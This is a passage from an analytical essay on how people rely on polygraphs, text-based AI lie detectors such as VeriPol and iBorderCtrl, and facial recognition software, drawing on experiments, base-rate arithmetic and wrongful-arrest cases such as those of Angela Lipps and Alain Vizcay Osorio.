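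Psychologists turned this effect into a research method. In *The Bogus Pipeline* (1971), Edward Jones and Harold Sigall proposed convincing people that a machine could read their true attitudes from their muscles. The experimenter would first have the machine "detect" answers the person had given earlier, which the experimenter had secretly obtained. The McGill researchers later used a similar trick with their hair-dryer scanner. The person would then have to predict the machine's readings on new questions. Jones and Sigall reasoned that people would answer honestly because nobody likes to have a machine contradict them. In an early experiment by Sigall and Richard Page, white American students described Black Americans less favourably when they were connected to such a machine.

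That result could mean that the students became more honest, or that they reported whatever they feared the machine would detect. In a 1978 experiment by Barbara Quigley-Fernandez and James Tedeschi, the experimenters knew the truth because their accomplice had given students information about a test they were about to take. Students connected to the fake machine were more likely to admit having received it. Believing in a machine can therefore produce true confessions even if the machine does nothing. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when connected to a working polygraph than to an inert one they believe in.

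Belief in the machine can also contribute to a false confession. In September 1973, Peter Reilly, who was 18, came home in Falls Village, Connecticut, and found his mother, Barbara Gibbons, fatally injured. The state police questioned him at length, gave him a polygraph test and told him he had failed. Reilly could not remember hurting his mother, but his questioners suggested that he had done it and blotted it out. He began to doubt his memory, said it really looked as though he had done it, and signed a confession. He soon took it back, but a jury convicted him of manslaughter in 1974. A judge ordered a new trial two years later. Prosecutors dropped the case after a new prosecutor found statements in the file from witnesses who had seen Reilly driving some miles away around the time of the killing.

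Normally a suspect is the one person who can check a lie detector, because he knows whether he is lying. Reilly lost that advantage once he accepted that his memory might have a gap. The polygraph was not the only cause, since he was also young, exhausted and newly bereaved, and the police pressed him in other ways. His case shows that a suspect can defer to a polygraph about his own guilt, but not how often this happens. Before the new evidence emerged, a field study that used confessions as ground truth would have counted his test as correct.

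### Why agencies keep using it

A polygraph examiner could work for years in good faith and hardly ever see a clear mistake. Some people fail and then confess, which seems to confirm the test. A loyal employee who fails and admits nothing looks just like a guilty one who refuses to confess, and a spy who passes is rarely discovered.

Agencies can benefit from polygraph screening even if the test is inaccurate, as long as people believe in it. The committee accepted that screening probably deters some wrongdoing, discourages some bad applicants and draws out admissions, although its evidence for the admissions was anecdotal. It also found that agencies had not settled whether the test was supposed to catch serious security violations or to elicit admissions of any size, and that they did not collect data in a form that would show how accurate it was. An agency that counts admissions can therefore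 report success even if the test catches no spies.

The test deters people better if everyone overrates it, including officials, but the committee worried most about overconfidence among officials. An official who thinks a pass means someone is safe may relax other precautions, and in the committee's example eight of the ten spies pass at the lenient threshold.

The report only partly changed policy. The Energy Department, whose nuclear laboratories had prompted much of the debate, later ended general screening of applicants and staff where there was no specific cause. It kept the test for certain high-risk posts and repeated it every five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed expanding the programme and abolishing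 screening among the options for Congress.

More recently the Pentagon has used polygraphs to look for people who talk to the press. The White House intervened in 2025 after an adviser to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that he and his team might soon have to take the test, according to an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). That October, news emerged of a wider plan under which about 5,000 service members, civilian staff and contractors would be subject to random tests, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pentagon to require nondisclosure agreements, random polygraph testing* (2025). Leakers are presumably more common than spies, but false alarms would still be a problem. If the 16% rate from the committee's strict threshold applied, about 800 of 5,000 people who had leaked nothing would fail.

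In the Philadelphia Inquirer article, Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers, says the plan seemed designed to intimidate staff and ensure loyalty. A test can do that without being accurate. In 2026 investigators tested some of the highest-ranking US military officials in a leak inquiry, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, draws on 27 years at the CIA to warn against the certainty the tests appear to offer.

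The Pentagon has also been interested in using AI for this work. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) describes preparations under way as of July, and cites critics who say that scanning voices and faces for deceit has no scientific backing and will compound errors. In 2003 the committee already doubted computerised scoring, expecting modest gains at best. If a response isn't specific to lying, better software cannot make it so. A program trained on cases confirmed by confession also learns from a sample that overstates the examiners' accuracy, and the same problem arises for software that looks for lies in text.

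### Jurors and the "aura of infallibility"

Edward Scheffer, a US airman working as a drug informant, gave a urine sample that contained methamphetamine. Before the result came back, he took a polygraph test, and the examiner saw no deception when Scheffer denied using drugs. He wanted to present the polygraph result at his court-martial, but a military rule barred all polygraph evidence, and the court convicted him. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1998, with one justice dissenting.

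Thomas wrote in the lead opinion that there is "simply no way to know in a particular case" whether the examiner is right. He also argued that the polygraph's "aura of infallibility" could lead jurors to abandon their duty to judge credibility for themselves. Only three other justices joined him on that point. Four more, led by Anthony Kennedy, agreed that the continuing dispute over the polygraph's reliability was enough reason to uphold the rule, but they thought the argument about its aura demeaned jurors. They also found it inconsistent for the government to use polygraphs for vital security decisions while telling the court how inaccurate they were.

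John Paul Stevens, the dissenter, cited two experiments on mock jurors. In the first, 150 visitors to a science centre in Ontario read about a real murder case. About 48% of those who read only the case voted to acquit, compared with 72% of those who also read that the defendant had passed a polygraph test. When the judge warned that such tests were only about 80% accurate, 60% voted to acquit. Even with the polygraph evidence, the average rating of guilt fell short of "probably not guilty". Such a shift is not necessarily a mistake, because a juror who starts at even odds and believes that an 80% accurate test has cleared the defendant should think innocence four times as likely as guilt. In the second experiment, which used a different murder case, testimony from a critical expert eliminated the polygraph's effect on ratings of guilt.

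Later studies mostly found smaller effects. Myers and Arbuthnot (1997), in *Polygraph Testimony And Juror Judgments*, showed mock jurors a videotaped trial for rape and murder, and polygraph testimony did not affect their verdicts. *Expert testimony on the polygraph test* (2010) gave 190 people a transcript of a child abuse trial. They estimated that the polygraph was about 65% accurate, and polygraph evidence changed their judgments of guilt only when the only outside expert they heard from criticized the test. Lyle, Karr and Craig (2014), in *Effects of Media Portrayal on Mock Jurors' Use of Deceptive Polygraph Evidence*, compared a divorce case with three driving cases, one of them a homicide, and found that a failed test carried significant weight only in the divorce case.

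Newer technology may impress jurors more than the polygraph does. In *The influence of FMRI lie detection evidence on juror decision-making* (McCabe, Castel and Rhodes, 2010), 330 students read a two-page summary of a murder trial. Some versions included evidence that the defendant was lying, from a polygraph, a heat-sensing camera aimed at the face, or functional MRI, which tracks changes in brain activity. *Brain scans could influence jurors more than other forms of evidence* (Jarrett, 2011) reports that 76% of those who read about the brain scan thought the defendant guilty, compared with 47% to 53% for the other tests or no test. The students had probably heard that polygraphs are unreliable, but were much less likely to have heard the same about brain scans.

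The brain scan lost its advantage when cross-examination showed that it was unreliable. Reilly had no such help during his interrogation, because he heard about the polygraph only from the police who were using it. The researchers measured only how much the evidence affected verdicts, so their experiments don't show that jurors can tell a correct lie-detector result from a wrong one.

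## Software that labels written statements as lies

Software that looks for lies in writing needs only the text, while a polygraph examiner needs the suspect in the room. A single program could therefore screen insurance claims or visa applications in bulk. Its users would struggle to check its judgments, because people do little better than chance at telling lies from truths. In experiments, people have sometimes followed such software closely and sometimes ignored it, which seems to depend largely on whether they asked for its judgment.

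### Buying a verdict

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, began by collecting lies. They asked 986 people to describe a real plan for the next weekend, and then to describe someone else's plan as if it were their own. Authors could earn £2 if a later reader believed the false statement. After the researchers had removed poor answers, 1,536 statements remained, half of them lies.

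The lies are hard to spot. In one true statement that von Schenk and colleagues published, the writer plans to pick up Taco Bell with a sister-in-law and then do crafts at home. In a false one, the writer plans dinner with a sister-in-law, probably at Olive Garden or Outback Steakhouse.

The researchers trained BERT, an open-source language model from Google, to classify the statements, and tested it only on statements it had not been trained on. It was right 66.9% of the time. They then gave 2,040 new participants, the judges, one statement each. The judges earned £0.50 for a correct answer. They knew that half of all the statements were lies and that an accusation put the author's bonus at risk. The instructions called the software "state-of-the-art" but did not give its accuracy. Each of the four conditions had 510 judges.

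| What the judges received | Accused the author | Judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No software | 19.2% | 46.5% |
| The verdict, without asking | 30.4% | 56.5% |
| The verdict, if they paid £0.05 | 31.8% | 50.8% |
| The same offer, but a refund instead of the verdict | 23.1% | 48.4% |

When the software labeled a statement a lie, 40.2% of the judges who had been given the result without asking for it accused the writer of lying, compared with 84.9% of those who had paid for it.

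About 31% of the judges who could buy a verdict did so. They accused 58.1% of their authors, compared with 19.7% for the judges who didn't buy. The refund condition tests whether this gap arises because suspicious people are more likely to want a verdict. Its judges read the same offer and learned only after asking that they would get no answer. About 32% asked, and they accused 28.1% of authors, compared with 20.8% for those who didn't ask. The askers should be the same kind of people as the buyers, so the 30-point difference between those two groups comes from the verdict itself. The seven-point gap between askers and non-askers may be chance (p = 0.07), but with only 164 askers the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in suspicion.

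Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the judges who were shown the software's verdict without asking for it were a mixture of people who would have bought it and people who ignored it. If 31% of them accused at the buyers' rate of 84.9% when the software flagged a lie, and the rest accused at about 20%, as if there were no software, the overall rate would be 40.4%, close to the observed 40.2%. Paying may therefore not have made anyone more likely to follow the verdict. But a group in which everyone gave the verdict a little weight could produce the same rate, so the match isn't proof.

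Judges without the software believed 81% of statements. Judges who were shown its verdict without asking for it believed 87% of the statements it labeled "truth", so that label lowered accusations by six percentage points. A "lie" label raised them by 21 points. The 87% figure is therefore weak evidence that judges prefer verdicts that accuse nobody.

These judges rejected most of the software's accusations but showed little sign of knowing which ones to reject. They made 155 accusations, of which 94 were correct. If they had accepted and rejected the software's verdicts without any insight into the statements, about 89 would have been correct, and chance could easily explain the difference of five.

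### If one statement in twenty is a lie

The software flagged 80.8% of the lies but also 47.1% of the true statements. The probability that a flagged statement is a lie therefore depends heavily on how common lies are, as in polygraph screening.

| Per 1,000 statements | Half are lies | One in 20 is a lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lies flagged | 404 | 40 |
| True statements flagged | 235 | 447 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 63% | 8% |

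A flag multiplies the odds that a statement is a lie by only 1.7. It is worth acting on if half the statements are lies and nothing else is known. But if only one statement in twenty is a lie, a user who followed every flag would make eleven false accusations for each correct one. The software would judge 54% of those statements correctly, compared with 95% for someone who believed them all.

### Overruling the software

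An earlier experiment found that people given a lie detector barely used it. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, trained a program on true and false descriptions of people's plans for the coming week. They asked 586 people to rate statements on a slider from "certainly truthful" to "certainly deceptive". Some started from the middle of the slider. Others started from the program's estimate, and of these, some could move the slider freely while the rest could shift it by at most 10 points out of 100.

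| | Correct overall | Lies caught | True statements accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule the program | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who were free to overrule the program were almost exactly as accurate as people without it. Both groups agreed with the program about 47% of the time, as one would expect if it had no influence. They had some reason to try, since they earned £0.25 for each correct judgment. The 67% in the last row is little evidence that people and the program work well together, because a 10-point limit leaves most of the program's verdicts in place.

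Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped that people would notice implausible details that a program would miss, such as a plan to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, where it doesn't run. But few people know enough about a stranger's week to find such mistakes, and participants did no better than chance even on the statements the program was least sure about.

People follow the software more closely when they are told it is more accurate. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 participants statements about events such as surgery and car accidents, with verdicts from a fictitious AI. Participants were told that it was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and a slider showed its confidence in each verdict. Their ratings were closer to those of the more accurate AI. But when the AI labeled a statement a lie,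 participants rated the statement 19 points more truthful on average than the AI had, on a 100-point scale. When the AI labeled a statement true, they rated it only five points less truthful than the AI had. The more confident the AI was, the further their ratings were from its own, especially when it labeled a statement a lie.

Loconte and colleagues expected the opposite for the accurate AI, and they interpret the result as an aversion to confident accusations. Part of the pattern follows from the scale, however. Someone who ignores the AI and rates every statement 50 will be 5 points from a hesitant verdict of 45 and 45 points from a confident verdict of 5. The distance grows with confidence even though confidence had no effect on the person. When the researchers measured only the size of the difference, it grew with confidence for "lie" verdicts but not for "truth" verdicts. Confident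 accusations may have put people off, but a general tendency to believe statements could produce the same asymmetry.

The evidence is clearer that participants wasted some of the AI's accuracy. The more accurate AI scored 0.90 and the people using it scored 0.76 on the index the National Research Council used for the polygraph, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The weaker AI scored 0.54 and the people using it scored 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants earned nothing for being right, and a financial reward might have changed how much they relied on the AI.

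### Advisers of unknown quality

People can also follow software that is worse than they are. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of the 1950s American game show *To Tell the Truth*, in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. The 545 participants each read five transcripts, guessed who was genuine, and then saw guesses from an AI based on GPT-4. The researchers had chosen the transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five. About half the participants learned its score before deciding whether to switch to its guesses.

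| AI's accuracy | Switched when it was hidden | Switched when they knew it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

When the score was hidden, people relied on all three advisers about equally. They expected each to be right about 60% of the time, but only the best one was. The best adviser raised accuracy by about ten points over people's own first guesses, whether or not they knew its score. The worst lowered accuracy by five points when its score was hidden, but didn't lower it when people knew the score.

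The benefit of telling people an adviser's score is less certain than this suggests. The two groups with the worst adviser finished with about the same accuracy (26% and 25%), because the group that learned the score had started lower. Some people also switched to the answer of an adviser they knew was less accurate than a random guess among three contestants. But the results for hidden scores are what we would expect from the arithmetic of disagreement. The participants' own first guesses were right about 35% of the time, so they had little chance of noticing that an adviser was bad, and how much they used it depended on what they expected of it.

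### Why people accept or reject an accusation

Overconfidence explains some of the reluctance to use good software. Loconte's participants departed further from the AI's judgments if they thought they were better than it at spotting lies. Even those who knew it was 89% accurate rated themselves slightly above it on average. Participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have been justifying their earlier choices. In von Schenk's experiment, judges were more likely to ask for the software's verdict if they thought it would outperform them. Their estimate of its accuracy made no significant difference, and those who rated it highly tended to rate themselves highly too.

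People rarely accuse others of lying, and overconfidence doesn't explain why. Von Schenk's judges without software accused only 19% of authors, even though they knew that half the statements were lies. Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. This habit is reasonable where most statements are true.

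The judges may also have believed authors out of kindness. A judge who can't tell truth from lies has the same chance of earning £0.50 either way, so believing the author protects the author's bonus without reducing the judge's expected earnings. But Kleinberg and Verschuere's unaided participants labelled only about 23% of statements as lies, even though their instructions mentioned no penalty for authors, so concern for someone else's earnings can't be the whole explanation.

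Software might make it easier to accuse someone of lying because people can blame the software if they are wrong. If judges bought verdicts for that reason, those who expected to feel guiltiest about a false accusation should have been the most likely to buy them, but they weren't. This is weak evidence against the idea, because an anonymous judge who never meets the author has little blame to shift. A more direct test would vary whether people had to answer for a false accusation, which none of these experiments did.

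So people make few accusations because they tend to believe statements, and overconfidence explains some of their resistance to advice. Neither explanation requires people to know when the software is wrong.

### VeriPol and iBorderCtrl

Spain's National Police introduced VeriPol in 2018 to find false robbery reports. According to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), the words "lawyer" and "insurance" made a report look false to the program, while mentions of a bus or a number plate made it look true. Police officers explained in AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* that they write up complaints in their own words. VeriPol's results therefore depended partly on the officer's wording.

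The labels used to train VeriPol were also weak, because a single experienced officer had judged which of the 1,122 reports were true and which were false. In a 2017 pilot, 83.5% of the reports that VeriPol flagged ended with the complainant confessing to a lie. But as in polygraph studies, confessions don't reliably show that the flags were correct, because police can use a flag to choose whom to press for a confession.

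VeriPol's developers reported that it wrongly flagged 5% of true reports and missed 11% of false ones in its training data. They suspected that many false reports went undetected, and pointed to a police department where 57% of reports were false. At that rate, about 96% of VeriPol's flags would be correct. At the official 2015 rate of 4%, about 43% would be correct, even if the program did as well on new reports as on its training data.

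Officers told AlgorithmWatch that they lacked training in VeriPol, and some found it inaccurate. The police ran 49,702 complaints through it in 2019 but only 3,762 in 2022, and stopped using it in October 2024. The interior ministry said its results had no validity in court. VeriPol had been in service for six years, which Loconte and colleagues overlooked when they wrote in December 2025 that computerised credibility assessment was not yet in use in real life.

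The EU spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a project to detect lies from travellers' faces. Travellers answered an animated policeman's questions over a webcam at home, and a border guard later saw their score. For *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), a reporter for The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border. She answered honestly, but it classified four of her 16 answers as false. It recommended further checks, which the guards did not carry out. She saw her result only after formally requesting her data.

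The developers had reported 75% accuracy in a test on 32 people. If the software misjudges a quarter of honest answers, an honest traveller would get four false alarms in 16 questions on average, the same number the reporter got. If the errors are independent, only about one honest traveller in 100 would answer all 16 questions without a false alarm.

The pilot left the system's accuracy largely unknown. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, a page by a politician who sued for the project's documents, the European Commission admitted that the project had not evaluated the system's error rate or the share of people it classed as liars. EU courts gave Breyer only partial access to the documents and kept details of the technology's reliability secret as commercial information. A later EU project, TRESSPASS, also tested technology for judging travellers' sincerity.

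### Lie detectors under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI lie detectors used by police or border authorities as high-risk but doesn't ban them, so they must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives examples such as a system that supplies a credibility indicator while an officer questions a traveller, and one that analyses a visa applicant's voice. Tools that assess the plausibility of an asylum seeker's account also count as high-risk, but software that only transcribes or translates the interview does not. Not all the obligations are in force yet. *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a guide from the software company Belitsoft, gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which high-risk systems must be in a public register.

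According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a maker can't escape the rules for high-risk systems just by adding a human to the process, and human oversight is itself a requirement for such systems. For a lie detector, this means that an officer who probably can't tell who is lying oversees software that is often wrong.

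Suppose one traveller in twenty lies, and the software and the officers perform as they did in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment. Out of 1,000 travellers, the software alone would accuse 380 honest people and 38 liars. Officers who were free to overrule it would accuse about 228 honest people and 12 liars. They would accuse fewer honest people only because they would accuse fewer people overall. About 5% of their accusations would be correct, the same as if they had picked travellers at random.

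## Facial recognition in police investigations

Detectives can check a facial recognition match by looking at the two photographs, but they often miss errors because people are poor at comparing strangers' faces and the software has already selected for resemblance. Their check ought to work much better than that of border officers, who have almost no evidence to weigh against software that labels a traveller a liar.

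### Searching a million faces

A phone that unlocks for its owner's face compares it with one stored face. Police usually need a one-to-many search, in which software compares one photograph, the probe, with every photograph in a database. A neural network first turns each photograph into a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network until two pictures of the same person give vectors that point in nearly the same direction and pictures of different people don't. The software then scores the resemblance between the probe (vector a) and a database photograph (vector b), often with the cosine of the angle between them:

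s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The software ranks the database by this score and shows an officer the top few results, called a candidate list.

Someone always ranks first. If the culprit isn't in the database, the top place goes to whichever innocent person looks most like the probe. Police can set a minimum score, but in a large database some innocent people will reach it. Suppose that photographs of two different people reach the minimum in one comparison out of 100,000. A search of a million photographs will then return, on average,

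1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

innocent lookalikes. If the culprit is in the database and reaches the minimum too, a person picked at random from the eleven candidates has a 1 in 11 chance of being the culprit. If there is only an even chance that the culprit is in the database, this falls to 1 in 22. Even with a tenth as many false matches, 63% of searches would return at least one innocent person.

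The top-ranked candidate is more likely to be the culprit than a randomly chosen one, because a culprit usually resembles his own photograph more than strangers do. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) cites a US government test in which leading programs searched 1.6 million police mugshots. The right person was among the top ten candidates in 80% to 97% of searches, depending on the program, and software has improved since. But in that test, every person searched for was in the database, and the photos used to search were also mugshots. A detective may have only a still from a security camera, and can't know whether the culprit is in the database.

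### Choosing from the list

White and colleagues tested how well people check the candidates that facial recognition software selects. The Australian passport office searches its database to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. In the experiments, participants saw an applicant's photograph above eight candidates that commercial software had picked from more than a million passport photographs. They had to find the applicant or decide that the applicant wasn't there. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked candidate with a picture from the applicant's previous passport application. For adults, that picture was almost ten years old on average.

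In the first experiment, 36 students correctly judged 45% of the lists for adult applicants and 39% of those for children. The second experiment included passport staff and allowed 18 seconds per list.

| Who checked the lists | Lists judged correctly |
| --- | --- |
| 48 students and members of the public | 47.6% |
| 24 passport officers who use the software in their daily work | 48.1% |
| 7 specialist facial examiners | 69.1% |
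| Someone who always answers "not there" | 50% |

The last row follows from the design, since half of the lists contained no match and someone who always answered "not there" would be right on those. The passport officers scored slightly below that, although always answering "not there" would never catch a fraud. Officers with more years in the job were no more accurate. The specialists did better mainly because they picked the wrong person less often, and they missed about as many true matches as everyone else. The experiment can't show whether training or natural ability made the difference, because there were only seven specialists and there is no information about how good they were before they started.

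In an older experiment with lists of ten faces, people made errors on only 30% of them. The age of the passport pictures explains some of the gap, but not the errors on lists that didn't include the applicant. White and colleagues think the software caused those errors, because searching more than a million faces turns up closer lookalikes than a researcher could find in a small collection. If they are right, a bigger database makes the software more likely to find the culprit but also makes the officer's job harder. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* makes the same prediction about fingerprint databases, some of which contain tens of millions of prints.

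These were difficult conditions, and a detective can take longer than 18 seconds. But passport photographs have to meet quality standards that security footage doesn't.

### Labels and rankings

An officer usually knows what the software has concluded before looking at the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested the effect of this knowledge in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They asked 376 volunteers to compare twelve pairs of faces, selected with the help of software to be difficult. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and read that it came from a computer or from a human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the right answer. The researchers excluded 33 people who failed an easy check with celebrity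 faces.

| Label | Matching faces judged "same" | Different faces judged "same" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

Earlier researchers had suggested that labels distract people from the faces. Howard and colleagues tested this with signal detection theory, which assumes that a person senses how similar two faces are and answers "same" if the similarity exceeds some threshold. A distracted person would become less sensitive to the difference between matching and non-matching faces. The usual measure of sensitivity is

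d′ = z(matching faces judged "same") − z(different faces judged "same")

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity was 1.39 without a label, 1.24 with "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", and the differences were within the margin of error. The threshold did move. People accepted a weaker resemblance as a match when the label told them it was one. A small loss of sensitivity is still possible, but it isn't needed to explain the result.

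The labels had the same effect whether they supposedly came from a computer or a human, although more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18%) than a computer's (8%). The effect was also fairly small, with Howard's volunteers rejecting three-quarters of the false "same person" labels. They could keep looking at the faces, whereas people in Holbrook's drone experiment had to rely on memory, and most of them changed their answer when the robot gave a different one.

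Face recognition software influences people more when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people followed the software more closely when the faces were masked. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports a similar effect when people were rushed. It also describes an experiment in which the labels swayed people who had been told to ignore them.

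In experiments with realistic labels from accurate software, people still did better with the software's help than without it. But they did worse than the software alone, because they accepted some of its errors and overruled some of its correct answers. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that software also helps people notice mismatches when these are rare, as they usually are at a passport desk, though it can bias people too.

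Rankings can influence even experts in much the same way as labels. Fingerprint examiners use software that searches a database for prints resembling a mark from a crime scene, then decide whether any candidate matches. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) inserted 3,680 candidate lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners. Each list had 15 prints, and the researchers varied the position of the matching one. Its position affected how often examiners missed it. Prints that examiners wrongly declared a match were more likely to be near the top of the list, even when the right print was further down. In ordinary work it makes sense to look hardest at the first candidate, because the software usually ranks a true match first, and the examiners had no way of knowing that the researchers had changed the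 order.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a culprit's face with the faces of three candidates, to whom the researchers had assigned high, medium or low confidence scores at random. Participants tended to think that the candidate with the high score looked most like the culprit. In a second task, details suggesting guilt, such as a record of similar crimes, had the same effect, though they were also assigned at random.

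### Resemblance counted twice

Suppose that facial recognition software picks a candidate out of a million people because he looks like the culprit, and an officer compares the two photographs and agrees. The officer's judgment largely repeats the basis for the match. By Goldman's test for independent sources, the officer's agreement is evidence only if the officer would agree more often when shown the real culprit than when shown an innocent lookalike.

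Howard's figures allow a rough estimate of how much an officer's agreement adds. Volunteers who saw a "same person" label agreed with 72% of the correct labels and 25% of the wrong ones, so agreement multiplies the odds that a match is correct by 72/25, or about 2.9. For the candidate with a 1 in 11 chance of being the culprit, this raises the odds from 1:10 to about 2.9:10, a probability of 22%, so the candidate is still probably innocent. This assumes that the officer judges this candidate about as accurately as the volunteers judged their difficult pairs, and a blurred security still could make the officer less accurate.

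A witness doesn't provide an independent check on a facial recognition match. If police put the software's candidate in a photo line-up, the witness may choose him because he looks more like the culprit than the others do, which is also why the software selected him.

Investigators can easily mistake resemblance for confirmation of a facial recognition match. A letter from the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, quotes a bank investigator's memo about Kimberlee Williams, whom an alert based on facial recognition had suggested as the suspect in a series of fraudulent withdrawals. The investigator wrote that comparing arrest photos with stills from the bank's cameras "resulted in the identification of Williams". But the comparison used the same kind of evidence as the software, and anyone the software selected would probably have looked similar to the person in the stills.

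Evidence about where the candidate was is much more useful, because it does not depend on the candidate's face. It is also a good way to rule people out, since the ten innocent lookalikes in a national database will be scattered around the country and most will have been nowhere near the crime.

### Angela Lipps and Alain Vizcay Osorio

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition software to link a bank fraud suspect to Angela Lipps, who was in Tennessee. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She spent about six months in jail.

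Lipps said that she had never been to North Dakota. Ratanpal (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that her bank records put her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Police could have looked for those records, or for evidence that she had travelled to Fargo, before marshals arrested her, instead of leaving her to prove her whereabouts from jail.

Lipps was free by the end of December, after the authorities dismissed the charges. The police department at first denied wrongdoing, but in March 2026 its chief admitted errors in the investigation. He apologised to the community but not to Lipps, citing the continuing investigation. In September she sued the city and a detective for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). The city declined to comment on the lawsuit.

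Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 after a facial recognition match linked him to an attempt to cash a fraudulent cheque in Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the cheque. The police were investigating a specific event, so they could presumably have asked him where he was at the time before they sought a warrant. Osorio sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

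In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the suit. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found that Kilmer did not, at this stage, have qualified immunity, which shields officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling doesn't decide whether he is liable.

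In a third case, police may already have had evidence that should have stopped them. Officers in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, suspected a man named Dillon of trying to entice a child out of a McDonald's. Dillon said he had been more than 300 miles away. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer who applied for the warrant knew about a search of licence plate records, which indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around that time. The complaint says the application left this out, along with the poor quality of the probe photograph and physical differences between Dillon and the suspect. These are one side's allegations, but if they are true, better software would have helped Dillon, and so would an officer who gave the plate records as much weight as the facial recognition match.

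### No error rate from arrests

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. This can't be turned into an error rate, because police rarely count the searches that led them to the right person. Twelve wrongful arrests would be an error rate of 1.2% if the technology had led to 1,000 arrests, but 0.012% if it had led to 100,000.

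The dozen known cases are a minimum. Defendants who never learn that software suggested their names can't complain about it, and some wrongly accused people will have no bank records or other proof of where they were. Counting arrests as successes wouldn't show police how often the software is right, because Lipps's arrest would have counted as a success until the charges against her were dropped.

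A department could do better by recording every search and what other evidence later showed about the candidates. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the lists that staff routinely check, which would measure how often staff miss them. Adding lists without a match would measure how often staff wrongly pick a lookalike.

### "Investigative lead only"

Police rules often say that a facial recognition match is only an investigative lead, not grounds for arrest. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that a match does not by itself establish probable cause, the level of suspicion US law requires for an arrest. According to Osorio's complaint, the police department that arrested him also had a policy of treating matches only as leads.

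Officers have ignored such rules in more than one state. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes a lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, that cites testimony from the officer who arrested a man named Killinger. The officer reportedly accepted full responsibility and said that an arrest based on facial recognition needed corroboration, which this one lacked.

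Police sometimes apply for a warrant without fully explaining to the judge how they identified the suspect. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary of a brief supporting a defendant, says that a search returned photographs of several people and that the detective received a warning that the result was only a lead. In the application for a search warrant, the detective wrote that police had "received an identification" from a fusion center, an office where agencies share intelligence, and didn't mention the software. A judge who accepts this account defers to a detective who has deferred to the software, without knowing that software was involved. In Osorio's case, Meredith similarly saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he had settled on Osorio.

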